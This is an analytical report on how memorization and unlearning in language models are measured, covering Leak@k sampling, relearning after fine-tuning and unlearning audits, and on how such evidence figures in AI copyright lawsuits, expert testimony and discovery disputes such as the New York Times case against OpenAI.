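Most of these evaluations use greedy decoding, which gives one answer per question and can miss information that the model reveals in other answers, as in the 0.001 example. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew 200 random answers to each question and estimated how much the most revealing of k answers would disclose. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, where the score is the average chance that at least one of k answers implies the correct one. NPO, BLUR-NPO and RULE are unlearning methods, and the paper introduces RULE.

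| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The rise from 20.6% to 74.5% for NPO is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because the retrained model, which never saw the answers, rises from 16.9% to 62.2% by guessing many of them over repeated attempts. In one MUSE example, the correct answer to which bus route will replace route 666 is 669, which the retrained model also produces within 64 attempts.

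A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the original and retrained models a method closes. NPO closes about 69% of it with one answer and about 53% with 128 answers. So repeated sampling reveals knowledge that the single-answer test misses, but much less than it appears from the raw numbers.

RULE has the opposite problem. Its score of 4.1% is excellent if the aim is to block the answers, but far too low by the retraining standard, since a model that had never seen the data would get 62.2%. An outsider might notice that the model is strangely bad at these questions and conclude that someone had asked for the data's deletion.

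### What returns after further training

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether further training brings back apparently forgotten material. They applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open-weight model, using a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. They ran each method at four learning rates, then fine-tuned each resulting model once on the whole forget set.

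The original model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%. One method, which combines raising the loss on the forget set with a penalty for diverging from the original model, cut this to between 66.2% and 71.0%. Another, which trains on random labels, never lowered it below 74.3%. After extra training, both returned to about 77%. The researchers take this as evidence that the methods had only suppressed the information.

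The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy hadn't fallen far for these two methods and the extra training used the same data the model was supposed to have forgotten. Even a model that had never seen the data would learn something from it. A better control would give the same extra training to a model retrained without the data and compare how quickly the two improve. If the unlearned model learned much faster, it had presumably kept some of what it originally learned.

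Recovery after training on other data is more convincing, because the model can't be learning the answers from scratch. Xu and colleagues found that training on retained or unrelated data also restored performance, though more slowly. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues report a similar result for books. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced text from the test books, while the version trained to follow instructions mostly did not. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought most of the text back. Even Cooper, who disputes the coverage score behind these results, accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorized text. Llama's developer wasn't trying to unlearn the books, but the result suggests that any unlearning method that works by further training may only suppress text.

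Xu and colleagues also simulated up to 100 successive deletion requests. In some settings the model collapsed, doing badly on both the forgotten and the retained material, but further training restored its performance on both. Adversarial prompts, examples in the prompt and compressing the weights to lower precision all failed to restore a model in this state. A tester who relied on prompts alone could therefore mistake a temporarily broken model for one that had forgotten. In other settings the damage was permanent, but it also affected everything else the model had learned. They found one case in which a model seemed to lose the target material permanently and keep its other abilities.

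It is not yet clear what makes deleted text easy to recover. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes unlearning failures to syntax, which suggests that testers should also use data on topics other than that of the deleted text. Any routine update to a model might also bring back deleted text. A survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, concludes that tests of a model are not enough to establish that removal lasts through later updates. Testers would need to repeat their tests after each update.

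### Evidence for the person who asked

Someone who asks for deletion usually has to trust the developer's claim that it happened. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) proposes an audit in which the developer computes how far each text's average log-probability per token has fallen from the original model to the unlearned one. If the fall is large for the deleted texts and close to zero for the rest, the developer can show this to the requester.

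They scored eleven methods on TOFU for this property and three others: whether the model forgets the target, keeps its other abilities, and avoids leaking which data it has unlearned. No method passed all four tests. Only one fully kept the model's other abilities, and it failed the leakage test.

The researchers' own solution improves the scores but shows how little the audit proves. In the first stage, they take methods with a weak audit signal and train the model directly until log-probability falls by at least 6 nats per token, a factor of about 400. A model that had never seen a novel might still predict one word in four, so a model can score better on the audit by going far past the retraining standard. In the second stage, the original model writes each answer and the software checks it using the unlearned model. If the answer draws on deleted data, the original model tries again.

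The original weights therefore remain in use, and the unlearned model works as an elaborate output filter. This might be a good way to suppress outputs, but it would be a strange way to honour an erasure request. The audit can show that the developer made a second model that treats the deleted texts differently, but not that the developer stopped using the first one.

### Hazardous knowledge

Developers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. The methods are often the same as those for removing books, but the tests used for books only partly apply.

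A verbatim test measures whether a model can reproduce a particular text, so it can miss dangerous knowledge, which a model can explain in many different ways. GPT-4.1 scored zero for verbatim extraction from *A Game of Thrones* but still retold its prologue. Whether such a retelling infringes copyright is a hard question, but a good paraphrase of dangerous information is as harmful as the original.

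Skills are even less closely tied to the text they were learned from. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on unauthorized worked solutions to mathematics problems and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model might stop answering those exact questions but still be much better at mathematics for having trained on the solutions. Similarly, a model that fails a list of hazardous questions may have kept the understanding needed to answer others.

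The retraining baseline also applies to safety, where it may be most useful when it shows that unlearning would not help. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school chemistry curriculum. If a model trained without the hazardous documents is as capable as one trained with them, even perfect unlearning of those documents would achieve nothing, and the developer needs other safeguards. If the model trained without them is much less capable, the developer can use its performance as a target for unlearning. Such comparisons are expensive, but a developer could run them at small scale first.

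Repeated sampling carries over too, as long as the tester accounts for guessing. The WMDP benchmark uses multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security to estimate hazardous knowledge. Random guessing among four options has a 90% chance of hitting the right one within eight attempts, so a score that rises with more attempts is weak evidence of knowledge by itself. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also had models answer in their own words. After unlearning with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of the target topic, more attempts revealed more knowledge. This is better evidence than the multiple-choice scores, although they had no retrained model for comparison.

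After unlearning with NPO, the model scored a constant 26% on the biology questions, about what guessing would give. When the researchers added the option "I don't know", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish. These results make it hard to tell whether the model had lost the knowledge or just stopped producing sensible answers on the topic. The difference is crucial for an open-weight model because the studies of further training show that a broken model can recover.

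How rare a leak has to be depends on whether the user could recognize the right answer among many wrong ones, as with a leaked credit card number. Anyone making a safety case would have to state whom it is meant to stop, because that can't be determined from a rate of verbatim matches.

### What courts and settlements have ordered deleted

In the best-known deletion in a US copyright case, the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the book files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence. According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic also represented that neither dataset was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. The National Law Review reports that the judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic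 Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals have followed.

Destroying these files won't remove a memorized book from any existing model. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's statement is right, the model learned the novel from some other copy. Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books to train Claude, as Liu and colleagues note. A promise about two datasets concerns where the text came from and doesn't establish what the weights encode.

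In its complaint, The New York Times asks for the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works". Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model is legally a copy, US law allows courts to issue injunctions and order its destruction. US courts have not decided whether a model can be a copy, so none has ordered a model's destruction on that ground. Privacy regulators may also seek the deletion of an entire model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement.

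Lemley and Cooper see good reasons not to destroy models, but they warn that unlearning is less simple and less mild than it appears. Removing a work completely from an existing model may be impossible, and trying can damage the rest of the model. For open-weight models, an order against the developer would not affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

A court that wanted more than a filter could order the developer to leave the works out of its next model. Developers replace their models often, so this would meet the retraining standard for the new model without the cost of an extra training run. The developer would still have to find near-duplicates and long quotations as well as the obvious copies. It would also have to avoid training the new model on text written by the old one, which might include passages from the same books.

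## Expert testimony: who runs the tests and who can check them

Most memorization figures presented in court come from experts paid by one of the parties. A scientist who doubted such a figure would ask for the data and code and rerun the test. US courts instead rely mainly on the judge, who can exclude unreliable testimony, and on the opposing side, which can question the expert under oath.

### What a judge requires of an expert

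Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party offering the witness must also show that each of these is more likely than not:

- The expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
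- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court explained how judges should assess the reliability of scientific expert testimony. A judge can consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. The Court meant these factors as a flexible guide, and in 1999 it ruled that judges must also assess the reliability of testimony from technical experts who aren't scientists.

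A standard extraction test does fairly well on these factors. Anyone can run it on text the model has never seen, and in Cooper and colleagues' test of OLMo 2, the false-positive rate for 50-token matches was 0.04%. The five-word coverage score in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* would be much easier to attack, because nobody has measured its error rate on unseen books. Experts must also apply their methods reliably. OpenAI's adversarial test of 19 articles may be sound for those articles, but it can't support a precise conclusion about 10.8 million.

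Courts apply a lower standard when admitting expert testimony than scientists do when accepting a result. A judge can admit a study that many researchers consider weak, without endorsing it, and leave the opposing lawyers to expose its faults.

Experts also can't tell a jury what the law is. They can testify that a model produced 1,899 consecutive words of a novel, but the court decides whether this infringes copyright. In the copyright suit over Google's generative AI, the plaintiffs want to exclude the testimony of William Patry, one of Google's experts, partly on this ground. Google (2026) summarizes their objections as improper legal conclusions, an invalid methodology and insufficient qualifications, and rejects all three.

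### Consulting and testifying experts

An expert hired to testify must give the other side a report that states every opinion and the reasons for it, the facts or data the expert considered, and how much the expert is paid. Lawyers can also hire a consulting expert, who helps them prepare but isn't expected to testify. The other side can normally find out what a consulting expert knows only in exceptional circumstances.

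| | Consulting expert | Testifying expert | Published study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and data | Usually stay with the client's lawyers | Go to the other side, often under a confidentiality order | Ideally open to everyone |
| Failed tests | Usually protected | Disclosed if the expert considered them | Ideally reported, though researchers often leave them out |
| Who checks the work | The client's own team | Opposing experts and lawyers, and the judge | Reviewers and anyone who repeats the test |
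| Who paid | Usually private | Stated in the report | Disclosed under most journals' rules |

The protection for consultants makes selective reporting easy. Suppose a consultant tests 5,000 passages and counts 10-token matches. At OLMo 2's false-positive rate of 1.84%, about 92 would match even if the model had memorized none of them. The lawyers could give only those 92 to a testifying expert. If the expert used greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, all 92 would match again, so repeating the test would not reveal that they were false positives. With a 50-token minimum, only about two of the 5,000 passages would match.

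In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the authors attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint, and OpenAI asked for all their prompts and outputs, including those that didn't support their claims. The law firm Akin (2026) reports that the court treated the unfavourable results as opinion work product, meaning material that reveals a lawyer's thinking. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the protection for such material as near-absolute. It treats expert witnesses' prompts as a separate question, because the other side can argue that they are part of the expert's disclosed method.

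The reasoning in *Tremblay* is sensible as a rule for lawyers, who need to be able to investigate a claim without doing their opponents' work for them, but a scientist needs the failed tests to calculate a success rate.

### Exhibit J

Exhibit J of The Times's December 2023 complaint contains 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing Times articles. The prompts were the openings of articles, and GPT-4 often continued them almost word for word for several paragraphs.

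OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products with "deceptive prompts", and that getting these results took tens of thousands of attempts. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* still describes the exhibit's results as "forced regurgitation". The Times's lawyers answered that looking for evidence of copying in a product isn't hacking.

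The number of attempts matters less than OpenAI suggests for judging whether GPT-4 had memorized the articles in Exhibit J. Even 100,000 attempts couldn't produce several matching paragraphs by luck, so if the text didn't come from the prompts or the web, the exhibit is strong evidence of memorization. But the number matters a great deal for estimating how many articles GPT-4 had memorized, or how often an ordinary reader would see one, because nobody can work those out from 100 successes alone.

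In March 2026, OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, and for permission to question the Times's expert consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request went to Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery disputes in the case. It is unclear how she ruled. *Tremblay* favours the Times, but it is a California decision and doesn't bind a New York judge. OpenAI also has a reasonable argument that a party shouldn't base its complaint on a test and then hide how the test worked.

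OpenAI could also check its own records. The News Plaintiffs say it searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the Times sued, but their description of what it found is redacted. Testing a model through a company's service leaves a record with that company, so a developer may be able to reconstruct a plaintiff's failed attempts without asking for them, while the plaintiff has no similar access to the developer's internal tests.

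### Access to the training data and chat logs

The publishers' experts had to search OpenAI's training data in a room in San Francisco, on a controlled set of machines that the parties call a sandbox. The publishers complain that there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replies that the Times had asked for a change of setup, that this wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times could run its searches again. In either case, the experts could repeat their work only on OpenAI's machines and with its cooperation.

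The dispute over chat logs took longer. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 but accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that implicated the plaintiffs' works instead. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

OpenAI appealed to Judge Stein, arguing that the publishers themselves considered only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations (0.001% to 0.006%) potentially relevant. OpenAI (2025) added in December that removing the details that identify a user can still leave private information in a conversation.

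The privacy objection deserves weight, since millions of people uninvolved in the case wrote those messages. But under OpenAI's alternative, only OpenAI would have searched the conversations. An expert who receives only the matches can't check whether the search missed any, for example because it required exact wording. The parties could perhaps have asked a neutral expert to run both sides' software on all 20 million conversations and release only the matches, though the publishers would still have had to trust that expert.

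Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as the National Law Review reports. He reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible.

OpenAI had already produced a version of the sample on 15 December, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called this version unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted one on 22 January. OpenAI says that it has complied with the order and that its access controls stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. Those controls protect users, but they also prevent outside researchers from repeating the experts' analysis.

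OpenAI opposed handing over the 88 million conversations from before the regurgitation filter, calling them unrepresentative, "irrelevant and useless". In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them. Bloomberg Law reports that she left the details of her reasoning to a later opinion and put off deciding on sanctions.

In May, OpenAI told the publishers that the largest part, a set of 78 million conversations, had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers reply that OpenAI either produced it by accident or buried it. Either way, the two sides spent months fighting over data that the publishers' experts could have opened but didn't know how to identify. OpenAI had also told them that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. A researcher who publishes a dataset is expected to explain what is in it, and access without an explanation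 can be nearly useless.

### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding its ability to search its training data and chat logs. In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers had told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025, an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, swore that the company's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large set of chat logs for specific content. The publishers say that OpenAI had already done both kinds of search in Project Giraffe, its internal work on regurgitation.

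Monaco was testifying on OpenAI's behalf, so the company had to prepare him to answer for what it knew. After his first deposition in January 2026, Wang found that his testimony was insufficient and that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. Wang (2026) granted the publishers another three and a half hours with him. According to the publishers, Monaco then admitted that OpenAI could search output logs and had compiled sets of 78 million and 10 million conversations with identifying details removed. The public version of the motion omits most of his words.

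OpenAI filed its opposition in August. *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026) quotes the company as calling the motion an "end run around proving their case" and citing the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent producing evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports its argument that the publishers mischaracterized events and are complaining about routine practice in a hard-fought case. OpenAI had earlier told Wang that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different, though closely related, question from the publishers'.

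Some of the statements could be consistent. A tool that searches 78 million prepared conversations doesn't make it easy to search tens of billions in compressed storage, and much of Monaco's testimony was about the full logs. His August 2025 statement about removing personal details from the 20 million conversations is harder to explain. He called that sample "far larger than any dataset I have previously scrubbed using this API", although OpenAI had already removed such details from 78 million conversations. The statement may be literally true if the earlier project used a different tool or if other people ran it. Even then, it would have given the wrong idea of what OpenAI could do to a judge who was using such estimates to decide how large the sample should be.

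The publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. In January 2025, Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs, and asked whether it could separate out the relevant ones. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to start preserving all output logs it would otherwise delete. The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting logs. OpenAI had publicly opposed the order as an invasion of privacy, because it covered chats that users had chosen to delete.

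Under the federal rules, a judge can order measures to repair the harm when a party loses electronic evidence that it should have kept. The judge can presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. The publishers argue that OpenAI's denials prove such intent. The court had not ruled on the motion as of early December 2026. Even if the publishers win, their experts may be too late to run the tests they would have run with earlier access because, according to the Authors Guild, expert discovery ended in the summer.

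### Evidence that judges struck

On 6 October 2026, Judge Stein struck a supplemental report by Michael Lasinski, an expert for the book authors. He also barred the authors from relying on *Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books*, a paper by another of their experts, Tuhin Chakrabarty. The paper was potentially important evidence for the theory that machine-written books harm human authors without copying their work.

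According to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026), the plaintiffs announced on 2 October that they would no longer rely on a disputed study, and Judge Stein granted the motion to strike four days later in a single paragraph, "without opposition". OpenAI presents the order as a victory over a study whose funding it says the plaintiffs' lawyers concealed. The plaintiffs and the study's authors deny in sworn declarations that the lawyers funded it. Judge Stein didn't decide who was right about the funding or assess the study's methods. The order is therefore almost no evidence on whether AI-generated books dilute the market, and the plaintiffs can still use their other evidence of market harm.

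In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics. In 2025 the parties disagreed about how many of Claude's conversations the publishers should receive, and an Anthropic data scientist filed a declaration on the sample size needed. One citation in it had the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers explained that they had used Claude to format the citation. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph containing the citation and wrote that the mistake undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

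The article was real and dealt with a relevant subject, estimating the frequency of rare events. Sample size matters a lot for something as rare as regurgitation. OpenAI reports a rate of 1.2 per million ChatGPT conversations for news articles. At that rate, a sample of one million would contain no examples about 30% of the time, and a sample of five million, the number OpenAI says Anthropic was willing to produce, would contain none about 0.25% of the time. A false citation is a good reason to read the rest of a declaration more carefully, but it doesn't affect this arithmetic. A judge can spot a wrong author's name without help, but may not notice a badly chosen sample unless the other side's expert objects.

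### Sealed reports and personal stakes

When experts do object, the public often can't read the exchange. In the sanctions motion, the publishers cite their own expert on how the replaced conversations changed the sample of 20 million conversations, but his conclusion is blacked out. The judge and the opposing side can read it, but outside researchers can't use it to check whether the regurgitation rate from that sample is sound.

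Users' privacy and OpenAI's trade secrets justify some of this secrecy, though more for some parts of a report than others. An expert could publish the definition of a match, the number of prompts, the settings, the false-positive rate and the distribution of match lengths without revealing anyone's conversation. Readers could then answer many of the questions that the parties' percentages leave open. Publishing the exact prompts is harder to justify if they still work, since other people could use them to extract books.

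Federal judges can also appoint their own expert under Rule 706, although they rarely do. That expert could run the same test on both sides' chosen works, with a negative control, and see the data that confidentiality orders keep from everyone else. The expert would have no incentive to look for a favourable number, but would still have to judge which prompts and settings are realistic. The parties would also lose some control over evidence that could decide the case.

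It might also be hard to find someone suitable, because the people who know most about extraction have often worked with a developer, advised a party or written papers that one side cites. Disclosure helps readers judge such interests, as with Lemley's statement that he had represented defendants in several AI cases. But an interest doesn't make a measurement wrong. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 70B and check whether it reproduces *Harry Potter*, whoever ran the test first. Readers can't check the regurgitation rate in ChatGPT's logs, so they have to rely much more on the people who reported it.

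Even researchers who don't testify can acquire a stake in the result. Cooper, whose papers are important to both sides of the argument about copies in model weights, published a statement on personal stakes in 2026 and has decided not to start new work in the area for now.

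## Whether lawsuits distort what researchers measure

Cooper's note on *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* ends with a wider complaint about the field. Cooper writes that a growing share of the work on copyright and AI comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits, and that many recent papers rest on basic misconceptions about memorization. Cooper puts many of these down to honest mistakes, but some to sloppiness or "an interest in a certain argument winning the day". If this is right, lawsuits may be changing the science as well as using it. The argument that they distort it has four premises:

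1. The elements of a legal claim reward some measurements more than others.
2. Money, access and attention go to the measurements that the law rewards.
3. Researchers therefore measure other properties less.
4. People cite results obtained for one purpose as evidence on a different question.

This argument combines the complaint that lawsuits influence which topics researchers choose with the complaint that they distort the results. Lawsuits can influence the choice of topics without making any results wrong. If everyone studied bestsellers and accurately reported how much of each one a model had memorized, the field would lack data on other books but have no false results. A measurement is distorted when the number is misleading, for example because the tester's matching rule inflates it or because someone quotes the rate for bestsellers as the rate for all books. Studying neglected topics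 wouldn't correct a misleading number, although it would fill gaps in the research.

### What a legal claim rewards

The suit over Copilot, a coding assistant built by GitHub and OpenAI, is the clearest example of a legal rule rewarding one kind of measurement. Programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub sued under a US statute that forbids removing authors' names, copyright notices and licence terms from a work, alleging that Copilot reproduced their code without this information. In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar held that the claim covers only identical copies, not similar ones, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). He dismissed the claim, noting that the programmers hadn't identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work", as Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright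 Claim Tossed* reports.

Under that rule, only an exact match would help the plaintiff win this claim, so a copy with one renamed variable would not count. A test for near-verbatim copies would still reveal more about what Copilot had memorized.

Plaintiffs with ordinary infringement claims want a different measurement, one that catches altered copies, because courts ask whether two works are substantially similar. Lemley and Cooper cite a 1947 decision that infringement includes copies with "colorable alterations to disguise the piracy". So copyright law as a whole doesn't push researchers towards exact matching, even though one part of it did.

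A later ruling can also remove the incentive to design a benchmark around a legal rule. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Copilot claim. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The complaint had included examples that the programmers called "essentially verbatim". Under that reasoning, even perfect copies probably wouldn't have saved the claim, so a benchmark designed around Judge Tigar's rule would now be of little use to either side.

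Sometimes the legally relevant measurement is also better scientifically. Liu and colleagues reported the longest verbatim passages alongside their coverage score because longer sequences "carry greater legal significance". Cooper accepts those passages as genuine extraction. The coverage score is disputed, and it doesn't correspond to any legal rule.

### Where the money, access and attention go

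Litigation has paid for measurements that nobody else was making. The parties in the OpenAI cases ran very large forced tests and searched millions of real conversations because the results could affect the fair use defence. Nobody seems to have published what the parties spent on these tests or compared it with ordinary research funding, so it's hard to say how much litigation has shifted what gets measured.

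Lawsuits also seem to affect which works researchers test. In 2024, after The New York Times had sued OpenAI, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr described using fine-tuning to extract news articles from ChatGPT. Cooper reproduces an example from their post that shows pieces of Times articles. In their study of open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues deliberately included books by the authors suing Meta. Both are choices about what to study, and the second didn't favour the plaintiffs, because the models had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, the lead plaintiff's book.

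Legal concerns other than copyright also attract attention. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in July 2023 that reports of people's sensitive information leaking were a major concern behind the agency's investigation of OpenAI. A regulator with that concern wants tests for leaked personal data, which are no use to a novelist with a copyright claim.

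### Properties that get less attention

The claim that lawsuits crowd out other research requires evidence that researchers pay little attention to some property and that lawsuits are the reason. For most of the likely candidates, at least one of these points is doubtful.

Personal data is probably the most worrying gap. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a policy brief on privacy law, points out that developers' standard memorization tests typically use ordinary text. These tests therefore don't directly show whether someone could induce a model to output sensitive information about a person. In the OpenAI litigation, OpenAI removed identifying details from the 20 million conversations before the publishers' experts received them. This was a sensible way to protect users, but it makes the logs nearly useless for measuring how often ChatGPT reveals personal data. Outsiders had no access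 to the logs before the lawsuit, though, so it didn't prevent a measurement they could otherwise have made.

Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a plaintiff gains nothing by showing that a model has memorized one. OpenAI even cites factual learning in its defence, giving the example of a model that learns from thousands of texts that John Adams was the second US president. Researchers still test factual knowledge regularly, including in unlearning benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE. It is harder to tell which document a model learned a fact from, but that would be true without the lawsuits too.

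Paraphrase is different because a good measure of it would be useful in court. Ahmed and colleagues noticed production models retelling scenes in new words but didn't measure this. The obstacle seems to be technical, because researchers haven't agreed how close a retelling must be to count as paraphrase, and a model might retell a famous plot it learned from reviews rather than the book.

*Hubble* (2025), which presents a suite of models built for studying memorization, does include a related paraphrase test. The researchers took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, put one sentence from each pair into the training data, and later checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. The models began to assign a higher probability to the inserted sentence after as few as four copies. This is good evidence that models memorize particular wording, but it doesn't show whether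 a model would retell a story in different words.

Most of the extraction research discussed so far uses English text, but lawsuits and legal questions in Europe have prompted work on other languages. GEMA's first case produced evidence about German lyrics, and *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate copying of style under EU law, tests models in both English and Dutch. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 reproduced almost none of the test passages in either language, with slightly more overlap in English. After fine-tuning on public-domain works, it reproduced nearly all of them exactly or almost exactly. Because the passages came from the fine-tuning data, the second result shows how easily a user can make a model memorize Dutch text, not how much copyrighted Dutch text the model had already memorized.

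The book authors' case against OpenAI is a poor source of evidence about obscure works. The plaintiffs include David Baldacci, John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, and together they have sold hundreds of millions of books. Models tend to memorize popular books more heavily, so a memorization rate based on the case's 212 titles would probably be too high for a typical novel. The news case is less skewed, because an archive of 10.8 million articles must contain many that few people quote. The academic study of 200 books from Books3 included 100 chosen at random.

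The case also leaves out current models. A court order limits it to seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI notes in its brief that its newer products, including agents and reasoning models, are not at issue. A court needs a fixed list because otherwise the experts would have to start again with every release. But the litigation therefore won't show how often OpenAI's current models regurgitate text. Academic studies lag too, for reasons that have little to do with lawsuits. Researchers need open weights to calculate exact probabilities, and experiments and publication take months.

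### Counting the papers

Counts of papers would be better evidence than examples, and one published count is close to what is needed. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, collected 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and used GPT-4.1 to sort them by the kind of privacy incident each was relevant to.

| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
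|---|---|
| A model leaks its training data | 48.4% |
| A user's chats are exposed through a breach or uninformed consent | 43.6% |
| A model infers personal attributes from other data | 5.8% |
| An agent or retrieval system leaks what it has access to | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public information about someone | 0.2% |

The last row covers only two or three papers, even though AI systems that search the web have made this kind of surveillance much easier. Mireshghallah and Li conclude that researchers have fixated "almost exclusively" on verbatim memorization and extraction. Their count doesn't support wording that strong, because 43.6% of the papers concern a different problem. The training-data category also includes membership inference, unlearning, model theft and private training methods, so a paper could fall into it without testing for verbatim matches.

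The count also can't show that lawsuits caused the imbalance. It covers ten years of papers, and most of those years came before the wave of lawsuits that began in 2023. Mireshghallah and Li's explanation is that large research communities had already formed around particular techniques, such as federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting everyone's data in one place. This seems more plausible than copyright as an explanation, since much of their work has no obvious use in a copyright case.

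Nobody seems to have published a count of memorization papers or benchmarks by language, type of work, or whether the researchers had copyright in mind. A useful study would compare what papers measured before and after 2023 to see whether a larger share focused on verbatim copying of books and news. It would also need a comparison group, such as research on memorization in medical models, where copyright suits are a much smaller concern. If exact matching became equally common in both groups, the lawsuits probably weren't the cause. Until someone does such a study, the claim that litigation has crowded out other research is a reasonable guess with no direct evidence.

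### Privacy papers in copyright cases

There is much better evidence that people misuse results after publication. Nicholas Carlini helped lead several of the early extraction studies, which lawyers on both sides cite. Carlini (2025) explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* why this is often a mistake. The researchers wanted to know what an attacker could steal, for example from a hospital's model trained on patient records. They therefore looked for personal data such as phone numbers and faces, while copyright lawyers usually care about expressive works. The researchers also chose prompts to find the worst case, which is a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

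Privacy researchers also tend to report a lower bound on memorization. Once Carlini's team had shown that GPT-2 leaked some of its training data, more examples would have added little to the privacy argument, so they stopped looking. Cooper adds that the standard view in the field is that a false claim of memorization is far worse than a missed example. The confirmed examples are therefore convincing, but their total is a bad estimate of how much a model has memorized.

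#### 109 images

A study of the image generator Stable Diffusion shows how much the choice of denominator matters. One court filing stated that, out of 175 million generated images, "only 109 were duplicates or near-duplicates of the training data". The researchers had started with 350,000 training images that the model might have memorized and generated 500 images for each one, for a total of 175 million. They identified 109 of the 350,000 training images among the results.

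- 109 out of 350,000 is 0.031%, or one in about 3,200.
- 109 out of 175 million is 0.000062%, or one in about 1.6 million.

The calculation in the filing counts each of the 500 repetitions per image separately, which makes memorization look 500 times rarer than in the first calculation. Carlini calls this larger denominator "just wrong in this context", because the repetitions were part of how the attack tested each image.

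The filing also divides a number of training images (109) by a number of generated images (175 million). A rate per generated image requires the number of generated images that were copies. If Stable Diffusion reproduced each of the 109 training images only once in its 500 attempts, it made 109 copies, and the filing's rate is right. If it reproduced them on every attempt, it made 109 × 500 = 54,500 copies, and the rate is 0.031% again. The number of copies could be anywhere in between, so the filing in effect assumed the lowest possible rate.

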